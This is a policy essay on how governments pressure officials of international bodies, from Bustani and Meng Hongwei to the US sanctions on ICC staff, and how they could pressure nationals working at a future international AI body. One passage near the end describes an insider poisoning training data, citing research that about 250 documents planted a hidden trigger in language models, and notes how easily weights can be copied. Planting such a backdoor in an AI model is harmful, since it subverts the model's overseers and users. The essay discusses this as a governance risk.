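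The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected each of these objections. It held that the Director-General was an international civil servant with the same right to a hearing as his staff, because the treaty banning chemical weapons forbids him and them to seek or receive instructions from any government. It also held that ending an appointment early was an administrative decision, regardless of the politics behind it or the rank of the body that made it.

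A fixed term protects an executive head because he knows that he will keep his post until it ends. If members had "unfettered discretion" to dismiss him earlier, he would be open to pressure and political change. The tribunal called this an unacceptable violation of the principles on which international organizations work. It left room for dismissal in cases of grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had received no such procedure, and the stated reason for his dismissal, a "lack of confidence", was extremely vague.

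The judges set the dismissal aside. They awarded Bustani his salary to May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and meant to give the money to the OPCW's technical assistance for developing countries. The judges did not rule on his claim that the members had misused their authority under American pressure, because they had already found the dismissal unlawful.

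Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had found a successor within months. The United States got the removal it wanted, and the organization paid the compensation from a budget to which every member contributes. The judgment gives a future executive head a good claim to compensation, but a government determined to remove him may consider that a small expense, especially if other states share it.

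It also applies only to dismissal in the middle of a term. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali as UN Secretary-General, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him, and he had no legal claim. Three days before Bustani's dismissal, governments replaced Robert Watson, the chair of the UN's climate panel, at the end of his term. Washington had declined to nominate him again, and press reports that Stanič cites blamed the American government and the oil industry. An executive head who hopes to be reappointed therefore has reason to avoid quarrelling with a powerful member over one of its nationals, and no tribunal is likely to learn why he waived that person's immunity.

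## Detention, work bans and sanctions, 2018–2026

The United Nations argued for both Mazilu and Cumaraswamy before the International Court of Justice. In the main disputes since 2018, home authorities have either acted too quickly for any legal procedure to stop them or used a power that immunity does not limit.

### Meng Hongwei's resignation from Interpol

Meng Hongwei became president of Interpol, the international police organization in Lyon, in November 2016, while remaining China's vice-minister of public security. In September 2018 he travelled to China, and on the 25th he sent his wife in Lyon a message telling her to wait for his call, followed by an image of a knife. She heard nothing more and went to the French police. On 6 October Interpol asked China about him. The next day China announced that it was investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation, effective immediately.

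Interpol accepted Meng's resignation at once. Its Secretary-General, Jürgen Stock, later said that the rules required this and that he had no reason to think anyone had forced Meng to resign. But the letter arrived on the day China admitted holding him, which was surely a reason to ask whether he had been forced. The League had also accepted Giuseppe Rocca's resignation, which his government had arranged, though Rocca was at least free to write and contest it.

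In January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking about $2 million in bribes. He had pleaded guilty and may well have taken the money, but his wife maintains that the case was political. The Communist Party had also accused him of refusing to carry out its leadership's decisions. It did not say publicly which ones, and nobody has shown that any of them concerned Interpol.

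Meng was an unusual international official. Interpol's presidency is a part-time, unpaid post, and the Secretary-General runs the staff. Interpol's constitution required Meng to represent the organization rather than his country, but he could keep a senior police job in Beijing while president. The agreement that sets out Interpol's immunities at its headquarters binds France, not China. Even a treaty with China would probably have protected him only for official acts, which do not include taking bribes.

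### Yemeni staff in Houthi prisons

The Houthis, an armed movement, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the north-west. Although they are not the country's recognized government, they run the police and prisons where many of the UN's Yemeni staff live. They detained a few of these employees in 2021 and 2023, then 13 in June 2024, eight in January 2025 and at least 19 from the end of August 2025. A World Food Programme employee died in detention in February 2025. The UN put the total in detention at 73 in early 2026. Some had by then been held for more than four years.

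The Houthis accuse detained staff of spying. In June 2024 they said they had broken up an American and Israeli spy network, and they broadcast confessions. The August 2025 arrests followed an Israeli air strike that killed the Houthi prime minister. The Houthis have argued that immunity does not cover espionage, which is generally correct, but the UN has had no chance to test the charges. Poland also kept its evidence against Alicja Wesołowska secret.

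Most of these employees are salaried, so the UN's immunity convention covers their official acts even though they were recruited locally. Yemen is a party to the convention, but the Houthis have no UN seat to lose, and criticism in the General Assembly does them little harm. The UN suspended its staff's travel in Houthi-held areas, stopped work in one northern province and moved its senior coordinator to Aden, where the recognized government sits. These steps left fewer people the Houthis could easily seize, but they also reduced aid to a hungry population, which limited how much more the UN could do.

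Nationality made a large difference to how long people were held. In October 2025, Houthi forces entered a UN compound in Sanaa and confined 15 foreign staff there. Most of the foreigners left the country within a week, while the Yemenis already in prison were not released.

### Afghan women at the United Nations

In April 2023 the Taliban, who had ruled Afghanistan since 2021 without any state's formal recognition, told the UN that Afghan women could no longer work for it. Foreign women could still do so. The Taliban had imposed a similar ban on women working for aid charities the previous December. Because the Taliban did not accuse the Afghan women of anything, there was no charge that immunity could block.

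The UN called the Taliban's ban on Afghan women working for it unlawful. Article 8 of the UN Charter forbids the organization to restrict the eligibility of men and women to take part in its work on equal terms. The UN told all its Afghan staff, about 3,300 people, to stay away from its offices for a month while it reviewed its operations. Keeping the men at home as well avoided appearing to comply with the ban. On 27 April the Security Council unanimously condemned the ban. The Taliban replied that it was an internal matter.

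After the review, the UN stayed in Afghanistan. It kept the women on its payroll, had many of them work from home, and said it would not replace them with men. This protected their incomes but left the ban largely in force. The arrangement might violate a strict reading of the *Duberg* judgement, which forbids an executive head to help carry out one government's policy. But women who defied the ban risked arrest, and the UN could not have protected them. Their position worsened in September 2025, more than two years into the arrangement, when Taliban security forces began to stop Afghan women at the gates of UN offices in Kabul and elsewhere.

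### Wu Hongbo on serving the motherland

A government does not need to pressure an official who already puts his country first. Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat, ran the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs as an Under-Secretary-General from 2012 to 2017. In December 2018 he described on Chinese state television how he had Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist with German citizenship, removed from a meeting at UN headquarters in April 2017. He said that a Chinese diplomat could not be careless about the country's interests and security and that, in the usual English translation, "We have to strongly defend the motherland's interests."

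Wu said he had Isa removed in China's interest, and he described himself as a Chinese diplomat at a time when his oath required him to consider only the UN's interests. A UN official of any nationality might also have thought calling security was justified, because China called Isa a terrorist and in 2017 Interpol still had a notice out for him at China's request, which it withdrew in February 2018. Wu could also have exaggerated his patriotism for a domestic audience.

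His account does not show that Beijing told him what to do, so he may not have broken the rule against taking instructions, but he did break his promise to serve only the organization. He had left the UN by the time he spoke, so it could no longer dismiss him. Another Chinese diplomat had already replaced him, and his own predecessor was also a Chinese diplomat.

### A ban on services to the prosecutor

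The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not one of its 125 member countries. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister. On 6 February 2025 President Trump responded with Executive Order 14203. The order declared that any ICC effort to investigate or prosecute "protected persons" created a national emergency. The term covers Americans and the nationals of certain allies that have not consented to the court's jurisdiction.

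The order allows the government to freeze the American assets of foreigners who take part in such efforts. It affects American staff without putting them on the sanctions list, because it forbids Americans to provide services to, or receive them from, anyone listed. The first person listed was Karim Khan, the British lawyer who was then the court's chief prosecutor.

The *Iverson v. Trump Complaint* (2025) describes the legal risk to an American who worked for Khan. His office had about 380 staff of more than 80 nationalities. Under the court's rules they were at his disposal, and the office brought its cases in his name. A legal memorandum, a witness interview or a request for a larger budget could therefore count as a service to a sanctioned person. The Treasury could impose a civil penalty of the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, even on someone who had tried to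 comply. A deliberate violation could bring a fine of $1 million and twenty years in prison.

The law behind the order exempts the exchange of information, but the Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists in full. An American could perhaps have sent Khan a published article but not written him a new analysis. Milaninia (2025), a former ICC prosecutor, noted in *Legal Challenges Mount Against Renewed U.S. Sanctions on the ICC* that the order did not define "services" precisely. Milaninia thought the order might not cover outside advocates but had little doubt that it covered staff.

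### Eric Iverson's licence

Eric Iverson, an American army veteran, had been a prosecutor at the court since 2010 and led its investigations in Darfur, in western Sudan. The order contained no exception for his Darfur work, although none of his cases involved a protected person. The United States had let the Security Council refer Darfur to the court in 2005 and was offering up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest of one of the men he was pursuing. In January 2025 an American diplomat had urged the Security Council to help bring the suspects to trial.

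After Khan's listing on 9 February, Iverson stopped supervising investigations and contacting witnesses. He was one of the few Arabic speakers on his team and handled its most sensitive sources, so foreign colleagues could not easily take over. On 7 April a professional association of international prosecutors asked the Treasury for a licence that would let its members, including Iverson, continue any work not directed at protected persons. Iverson sued on 5 May, arguing that the sanctions order violated his right to free speech, and asked the court for an emergency order.

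The Treasury issued a licence on 13 May, after an initial hearing, and Iverson withdrew his suit. His lawyers at Human Rights First (2025) said the government had "capitulated". The timing supports their account, although the Treasury had received the association's request five weeks earlier. The government avoided a ruling that other American employees could have cited.

The licence that the Treasury gave the association has the same number as the April request. *License No. ICC-EO14203-1370890-1*, issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, applies only to the association's members, is not transferable and expires on 30 June 2027. An American prosecutor covered by it can work, but only with his government's permission and for a limited time. Mussolini's permission bill of 1927 rested on the same principle.

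The ICC could keep paying Iverson, but it could not guarantee that he would not be prosecuted when he returned to the United States. His immunity as a member of the court's staff did not protect him there, because the United States has not joined the treaty that grants it. European governments considered "blocking laws", which forbid their own citizens and companies to comply with American sanctions. As Milaninia noted, such laws cannot stop the United States from enforcing its law against Americans.

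### Rulings for Americans and for foreigners

Other Americans did obtain rulings. In July 2025 Judge Nancy Torresen in Maine temporarily barred the government from enforcing the order against two human rights advocates. Twelve days later Judge Jesse Furman in New York issued a permanent injunction for two law professors, Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis. He held that the order restricted speech based on its content and that the government had offered too little evidence to justify the restriction. A New York court had reached a similar preliminary conclusion in January 2021 about an earlier Trump order on the ICC. *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, a Just Security article by one of the two professors, describes these cases.

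Both 2025 injunctions protected only the people who had sued. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law stressed that the Maine ruling left the sanctions on foreign officials in force. A sanctioned judge from Uganda or Canada cannot easily rely on the American right to free speech. The husband and daughter of Francesca Albanese, an Italian who investigates human rights in the Palestinian territories for the UN, are American citizens. They challenged the sanctions on her and won a preliminary injunction in May 2026, but an appeals court suspended it. Two of the court's judges suggested that the First Amendment might not protect a foreigner acting abroad.

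By the end of August 2026, the US government had sanctioned nine judges of the International Criminal Court, including its president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, as well as both deputy prosecutors and a senior trial lawyer. The court removed Prosecutor Karim Khan that July after allegations of misconduct, but the sanctions order still applied to his American staff because the two deputies who took over were also sanctioned.

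Three of the judges, Kimberly Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou, sued in New York in June. They argued that there was no real emergency and that the president had exceeded his powers. They also described losing bank services, credit cards and, in some cases, health insurance. Such losses may also affect American employees, because a superior who cannot use a bank or ordinary software is harder to work for, even when a licence permits the work.

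### The listing of the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the Treasury added the court itself to the sanctions list. Until then, an American interpreter or archivist who did nothing for a listed person could argue that the order did not apply. After that, an American in any job at the court was providing services to a listed entity.

The Treasury issued four general licences on the same day, which apply without an individual application. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) summarized what they permit:

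- for 180 days, activities necessary to maintain the court's operations;
- information technology services;
- transactions involving the court's pension plan;
- activities related to people in the court's custody.

The 180 days end in early April 2027. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave people about a month to end their dealings with Akane and the trial lawyer after the Treasury listed them in August. The State Department said the October licence would instead give the court's member countries time to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) called it a six-month ultimatum. The US government has therefore tied the work of the court's American employees to concessions that only other countries can make.

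Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a sanctions lawyer's or specialist's blog, quotes the titles of the four licences, none of which refers to employees. Running a court requires staff, so an American can presumably keep doing routine work and drawing a salary under the 180-day licence. Whether helping to prosecute an Israeli or an American would count as maintaining operations is less certain. If the Treasury lets the licence lapse, members of the prosecutors' association may still have their own permission until the end of June 2027, provided that it extends to a court that is itself under sanctions, since it was written when only Khan was listed. An American interpreter who is not a member would then need an individual licence or a court order.

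#### Consent to jurisdiction

Washington's main objection is that it never agreed to let the court try its citizens. "America never joined the court," said Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, when he announced the October sanctions. The international lawyer Marc Weller, in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), traces this objection to an old principle that no international body may judge a state without its consent. The United States also applies the principle to its nationals, and adds that its soldiers are unusually exposed because it deploys so many abroad.

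The court answers that it has jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality, as its founding treaty provides. A country can already try a foreigner for a murder committed within its borders without asking his government, and Weller argues that countries can delegate such powers to a shared court. He is more doubtful about the court's further claim that its founders could create an institution with authority in relation to every state, calling it "somewhat daring".

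The American position has also been inconsistent. In 2022 the Senate unanimously encouraged countries to ask the International Criminal Court to investigate Russian forces in Ukraine, although Russia, like the United States, has not joined the court. A government may still reasonably fear politically motivated prosecutions of its soldiers. That fear could justify forbidding Americans to work on cases against Americans, but it is a poor reason to stop an American from prosecuting Sudanese militia leaders.

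The administration's stated aim has grown. In August Rubio spoke of dismantling the court until it could no longer threaten American sovereignty, and in October he promised to continue "piece by piece", according to *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The order's breadth serves that aim, because every American who leaves weakens the court, whatever cases they worked on. The court called the October sanctions "an assault on the rule of law" and said it would continue its work.

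#### The suits since July 2026

Two advocacy groups sued in July 2026, and four larger organizations followed on 11 August. The four wanted the whole sanctions system struck down, according to *Lawsuit Challenging Executive Order 14203 and ICC-Related Sanctions* (2026) by Human Rights Watch, one of the plaintiffs. Judge Furman then ruled for two human rights groups in the United States, citing his decision in the professors' case, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*.

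*'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported on 24 November that Furman based the ruling on free speech and that it stops the administration from punishing Americans who engage with the court. The foreign judges seem to have fared worse. *International judges trying to overrule Trump get thwarted by one American jurist* (Unruh, 2026), published the same day on a conservative news site, presented the news as a defeat for them. If both accounts are right, an American may be free to assist an ICC judge whose bank accounts the United States can still freeze.

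An American employee who was not a plaintiff would be unwise to rely on Furman's latest ruling yet. The government can appeal, and since *Trump v. CASA* it can object to any injunction that protects people outside the case. Iverson was the only American on the court's staff to bring one of these suits, and it set no precedent.

### Who protected the official, and how quickly

Wu faced no visible pressure, so he does not belong in this comparison. For the others, the results were as follows.

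| Official | Immunity | Employer | National court | Time to protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng Hongwei | No protection in China | Accepted his resignation | Convicted him | None came |
| Yemeni UN staff | Applied in law, but the Houthis disregarded it | Protested and reduced its work | No effective remedy | Some still in prison after four years |
| Afghan women at the UN | Irrelevant, since there was no charge | Kept paying them | No effective remedy | Pay continued at once; the ban remained |
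| Eric Iverson | No protection in the United States | Could not lift the ban | His suit led to a licence without a ruling | Eight days after he sued, three months after he stopped work |

Immunity did not free anyone in the table. The table probably understates how much immunity helps, because cases that governments drop after a quiet letter from the UN's lawyers do not make the news. But immunity works only if the authorities are willing to respect it, and China, the Houthis and the Taliban had little to fear from ignoring the organizations involved.

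The employers were most effective at protecting staff pay. The UN could pay its Afghan women employees whatever the Taliban ordered, but it could not free staff imprisoned in Sanaa. Interpol had fewer options, but it could have refused to accept Meng's resignation letter from detention as valid until someone had spoken to him. This would have done Interpol little harm, and China would have had to explain the detention to the other members while Meng was still formally president.

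Only Iverson got his work back, and he had advantages that the others lacked. He lived in the Netherlands, beyond the immediate reach of the American police. He could also sue his own president in Washington, knowing that a court in New York had already blocked a similar order. But he still lost three months of work with witnesses in a war zone, and his permission to work expires in 2027.

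## What governments could demand of their nationals at an AI body

The Treasury licence that let Eric Iverson go back to work is an example of what staff at an AI body might need from their own governments. As of December 2026, though, no international organization develops advanced AI or inspects the companies that do. Some governments have their own testing institutes, and a few companies let private evaluators work inside them, but none of these people works for an international organization. International AI bodies exist only in papers and draft treaties, most of which cover chips and voting rights in far more detail than staff.

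### The United Nations scientific panel

The closest existing institution is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025, according to the UN. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They assess existing research. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the founding resolution, excluded military AI from the panel's scope.

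Secretary-General António Guterres said that members of the UN's AI panel would serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. Few rules support that promise. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the US-based Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution. The resolution did not settle how the panel would make its rules of procedure. By contrast, the UN's climate panel has a plenary of member states that decides such matters, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

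The members are not UN staff, so they do not take the staff oath. They probably count as experts on missions, as Dumitru Mazilu did, which would give them immunity that even their own governments must respect. UN regulations of 2002 also require experts on missions to promise in writing not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

The members keep their outside jobs, however, so a government can still put pressure on them through their employers. When the Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objected to the panel's funding, which comes from three high-income governments and a private fund financed by technology wealth.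 But a government would gain little by instructing a member, because the panel holds no secrets and cannot block anyone's actions.

### Staffing terms in the proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) covers personnel in more detail than most proposals. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would select researchers for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and seek broad international representation where possible. Staff would accept "lifestyle monitoring", non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses barring them from similar projects after they left. The paper does not mention an oath of independence, immunity or loans of staff from governments. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, adds that the consortium would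 hire worldwide and require security clearances.

Although these terms protect the body from its staff, they give staff no protection from governments. Background checks depend on home governments' police and intelligence files, so MAGIC's clearances could easily become a version of the American loyalty programme in which every member state takes part. The threat of prison also depends on governments, because MAGIC would have no courts of its own. A member state would have to prosecute, and a government is unlikely to prosecute one of its nationals for leaking secrets to it.

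Other plans call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The phrase is used for everything from a shared European computing centre to a global laboratory, and usually refers to CERN's pooled money and equipment. CERN's staff rules would also be worth copying. Article VI of its 1953 convention forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government and requires member states to respect this. But the article covers only CERN's own staff, who number fewer than 3,000, and not the more than 10,000 visiting scientists who use its machines while employed by universities and institutes elsewhere. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, several hundred scientists lost access because they worked for Russian institutes.

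CERN has also had an easier task than an AI body would. Article II of its convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, so governments have few secrets to ask their nationals for.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964. (AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The project would contract development out to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the people who built the system would be company employees. The draft treaty does not mention their nationality, loans of staff, oaths or immunity. It suggests constraints to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country, but sets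 no such condition for the people who would train it. Forethought also lists threats that other countries could use to bring Washington into the project, including banning their citizens from working on AI projects in the United States.

#### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall him. The text sets no grounds for recall and provides no hearing, which the tribunal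 found José Bustani should have had. Council decisions would need consensus, so neither government could remove a Director-General alone, but either could block a second term.

Much of the inspection work would go to people who don't claim to be independent. Inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", both present at the site, would have to approve medium-sized training runs in writing. The two governments would also interview researchers and supply auditors to high-risk organizations. This resembles Hankey's plan for national secretaries at the League, and it has the advantage that everyone knows whom the inspectors serve and each side can withhold its approval.

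The technical body's staff would be in a more awkward position. Article X requires the body to give Washington and Beijing all the information it receives. Article IV lets it collect copies of trained AI models, but under Article XIII governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Somebody on the staff would have to refuse a government that wanted a copy without the owner's agreement, and the draft provides no oath, immunity or job security for that person. It also has no rule on staff nationality.

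The omission is curious because Scher and colleagues quote, in a footnote, the part of Article VII.F of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute that binds staff to keep industrial secrets. The same paragraph also forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency and forbids member states to influence them. The draft agreement does offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and protection from retaliation, which could help an official whose government told him to conceal a violation.

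*Article III* of the September 2025 draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Technical Secretariat, structured much like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes placing full-time auditors from "verification authorities" inside high-risk organizations and compares them to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. Those inspectors are American officials in American power plants, so the comparison doesn't address conflicts between an employer and a home government.

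Governments would probably also want a say over individual inspectors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states must consent to each IAEA safeguards inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. Scher and colleagues propose giving countries a similar right when suspected sites are inspected. The United States and China would have most of the laboratories to inspect and many of the people qualified to inspect them. Each could therefore reject foreign inspectors it considered troublesome while putting pressure on its own nationals.

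### An order to stop work

The American government can already order its citizens to stop some kinds of technical work abroad. Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations) forbids "U.S. persons" to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence activities without a licence. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and support can include employment. The Commerce Department can extend the licence requirement under § 744.6(c) by publishing a rule or notifying people individually.

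In October 2022 the department used this section to restrict American help for advanced chip production in China. ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for printing such chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers there while it studied the rule. In May 2025 the department warned that Americans might need a licence to help train AI models for companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, if they knew the models would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. To apply the section to an AI body, the department would have to argue that the body's work could assist such a use. That would be difficult if the body only inspected laboratories, but much easier if it developed powerful models and shared them with China.

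The U.S. government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act without making that argument. The president must first declare a national emergency over a foreign threat under 50 U.S.C. § 1701. Section 1702(a)(1)(B) then lets him prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The sanctions that stopped Iverson's work are based on this Act.

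China has a similar power. Article 2 of its Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled technology that Chinese citizens provide to foreign organizations, as well as technology that leaves the country. In October 2025 the commerce ministry barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth producers without permission, though it suspended the measure a month later. A rule like this for AI could stop a Chinese engineer from working for an AI body in Geneva.

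### A summons home

Governments can most easily recall their own employees who are on loan. Under 5 U.S.C. § 3343, an American agency may detail an employee to an international organization, normally for up to five years, and the employee keeps agency pay and benefits. Auditors whom the United States "provided" to an AI body might well serve on these terms.

An American who does not work for the government may also have to return. A federal court can order a citizen abroad to appear as a witness under 28 U.S.C. § 1783, and § 1784 allows a fine of up to $100,000 for refusing. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this law and its use against Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in France who had ignored two subpoenas. The Court reasoned that he still owed his country the duties of a citizen. The State Department can also revoke a passport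 under 22 C.F.R. § 51.62 if it decides that the holder's activities abroad are likely to seriously damage national security or foreign policy. Britain's government can withdraw a passport in the public interest without a statute, under the royal prerogative, the executive powers that ministers inherited from the Crown.

China's powers mostly take effect once someone is back in the country. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security or interests. A State Council regulation, Order No. 841, added further grounds from 15 September 2026 (陈, 段 and 解, 2026, *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示*, a Chinese law firm's guide).

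China can now bar citizens from leaving the country if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). It can also bar people whose criminal activity abroad endangers national security, for six months to three years after they return. A central government department can impose this second ban, and so can a provincial government once a Chinese diplomatic mission has verified the conduct (Mok, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, 2026). Chinese embassies would therefore have a reason to watch nationals at an AI body.

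CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a Japanese analysis, reads Article 4 of the regulation as clearly allowing exit bans on national-security grounds, even where nobody has broken an export-control law. It cites reports that China barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI company, from leaving in March 2026, while the American company Meta was trying to buy the firm. China's internet regulator has said that the new rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

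#### Travel approval for Chinese AI researchers

China's reported practice goes further than its published rules. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies, according to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, stresses that this was not a total ban and that it might not cover the families of everyone under restriction. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who expected the list to grow. The number of people affected is unknown.

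If China treated jobs at an AI body in the same way, its approval would amount to the home-government consent that most states refused to write into the UN's appointment rules in 1945. Beijing could decide which specialists were allowed to apply, and it could keep their families in China while they served. An official who went home on leave might, like Mazilu, be barred from leaving the country.

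### Model weights and methods

A government could demand that its nationals hand over an AI body's secrets, and it would need to succeed only once. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the AI body might not notice the theft. Training methods are even easier to take, because a researcher can remember many of them. A government could therefore get much of what it wanted just by summoning a researcher home.

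China has the broadest law for making such demands. Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing their work, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. Chinese officials emphasize the words "in accordance with the law" and deny that the law makes anyone break another country's rules. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches, but it does not limit the duty to people inside China. A Chinese employee of an AI body who has family in China would be taking a large risk by relying on a narrow interpretation.

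The United States has no general duty like this. A court can use § 1783 to demand documents or other objects from an American abroad, and the Defense Production Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4555, lets the government require information from individuals and companies for national defence. These powers would work best on a project like Forethought's, because an American contractor could hold the weights in an American data centre. Forethought would try to stop the United States from using the weights alone by encrypting them and splitting them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to consent to any use. This would not protect the methods, which the contractor's engineers would know.

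More often, American law forbids people to share technology. Section 734.13(a)(2) of the export regulations treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Section 734.14(a)(2) applies the same idea to releases in other countries. If an American in Geneva explained controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law would treat this much like sending it to China. An AI body that used such technology would have to sort its staff by nationality or obtain licences for them.

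How much this matters depends on what the United States controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce it. Scher and colleagues suggest using the deemed-export system to help enforce a ban on dangerous AI research. That system would also restrict what American and Chinese staff could tell each other at the technical body they propose.

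### Covert work inside the body

Intelligence laws are also relevant to the last demand, that an official secretly serve his government while working for the AI body. Article 10 of China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies use necessary means at home and abroad. Article 12 lets the agencies form working relationships with individuals and give them tasks, and Article 7 requires citizens to keep secret what they know of this work. A Chinese official might therefore break the law at home by telling his executive head that an intelligence agency had approached him.

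British and American officials have no general legal duty to spy. In Britain, section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorize acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful, so a British official who agreed to copy files could be safe from prosecution at home, but the section does not require anyone to agree. American agencies likewise depend on volunteers or on other forms of pressure. The difference from China may be smaller in practice than in law, since Wu Hongbo apparently needed no order to act in China's interests.

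At an inspection body, a covert agent might warn a laboratory of a coming visit or leave a suspicious experiment out of a report. At a body that developed AI, he could tamper with the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not establish that so few documents could make a model secretly favor one country. Still, one employee with access to the training data could easily add 250 documents.

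### Exemptions for international officials

None of these laws exempts international officials as a group, although American practice has some narrower exceptions.

| Power | Exemption |
|---|---|
| American export regulations, §§ 734.13, 734.14 and 744.6 | No general exemption for international staff. Section 740.11 allows some exports without individual licences for IAEA safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. |
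| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, § 1702 | None in the Act for international staff. Since December 2022 many Treasury sanctions programmes have had a general licence for the official business of the UN and related organizations. |
| China's National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | None. The duty applies to every citizen. |
| China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12 | None for citizens leaving to work at an international organization. |
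| British power to withdraw passports | None. |

The American exceptions name particular organizations or purposes, so an AI body outside the UN system would need its own exception. The Treasury can also change or withdraw its general licences.

Immunity for official acts could partly protect nationals who work at an AI body. An American prosecuted for doing his job there could invoke the International Organizations Immunities Act, but only if the United States had joined the body and the president had designated it under 22 U.S.C. § 288. The president can revoke that designation under the same section, so a government that wanted to punish its nationals' future work for the body could first remove their main defence.

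### How easily governments could press AI specialists

Few people can do the work, so they are easy to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only some hundreds are critical to the most advanced systems. They counted 2,708 names on the published contributor lists for six model families and then allowed for companies that publish no lists. The total is therefore a rough guess, but it is small enough for a government to keep a file on everyone important to the work. Their draft would require each government to know its researchers in sensitive fields, and it suggests monitoring where they work. These measures would help to catch violations, but they would also give a home government a list of people to pressure.

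Scarcity also gives AI specialists some bargaining power. A government that forces one of its nationals out of an AI body may struggle to find a replacement of the same nationality, and it may want the specialist's skills at home too much to imprison him. The body would also suffer, because losing one specialist could end an area of its work.

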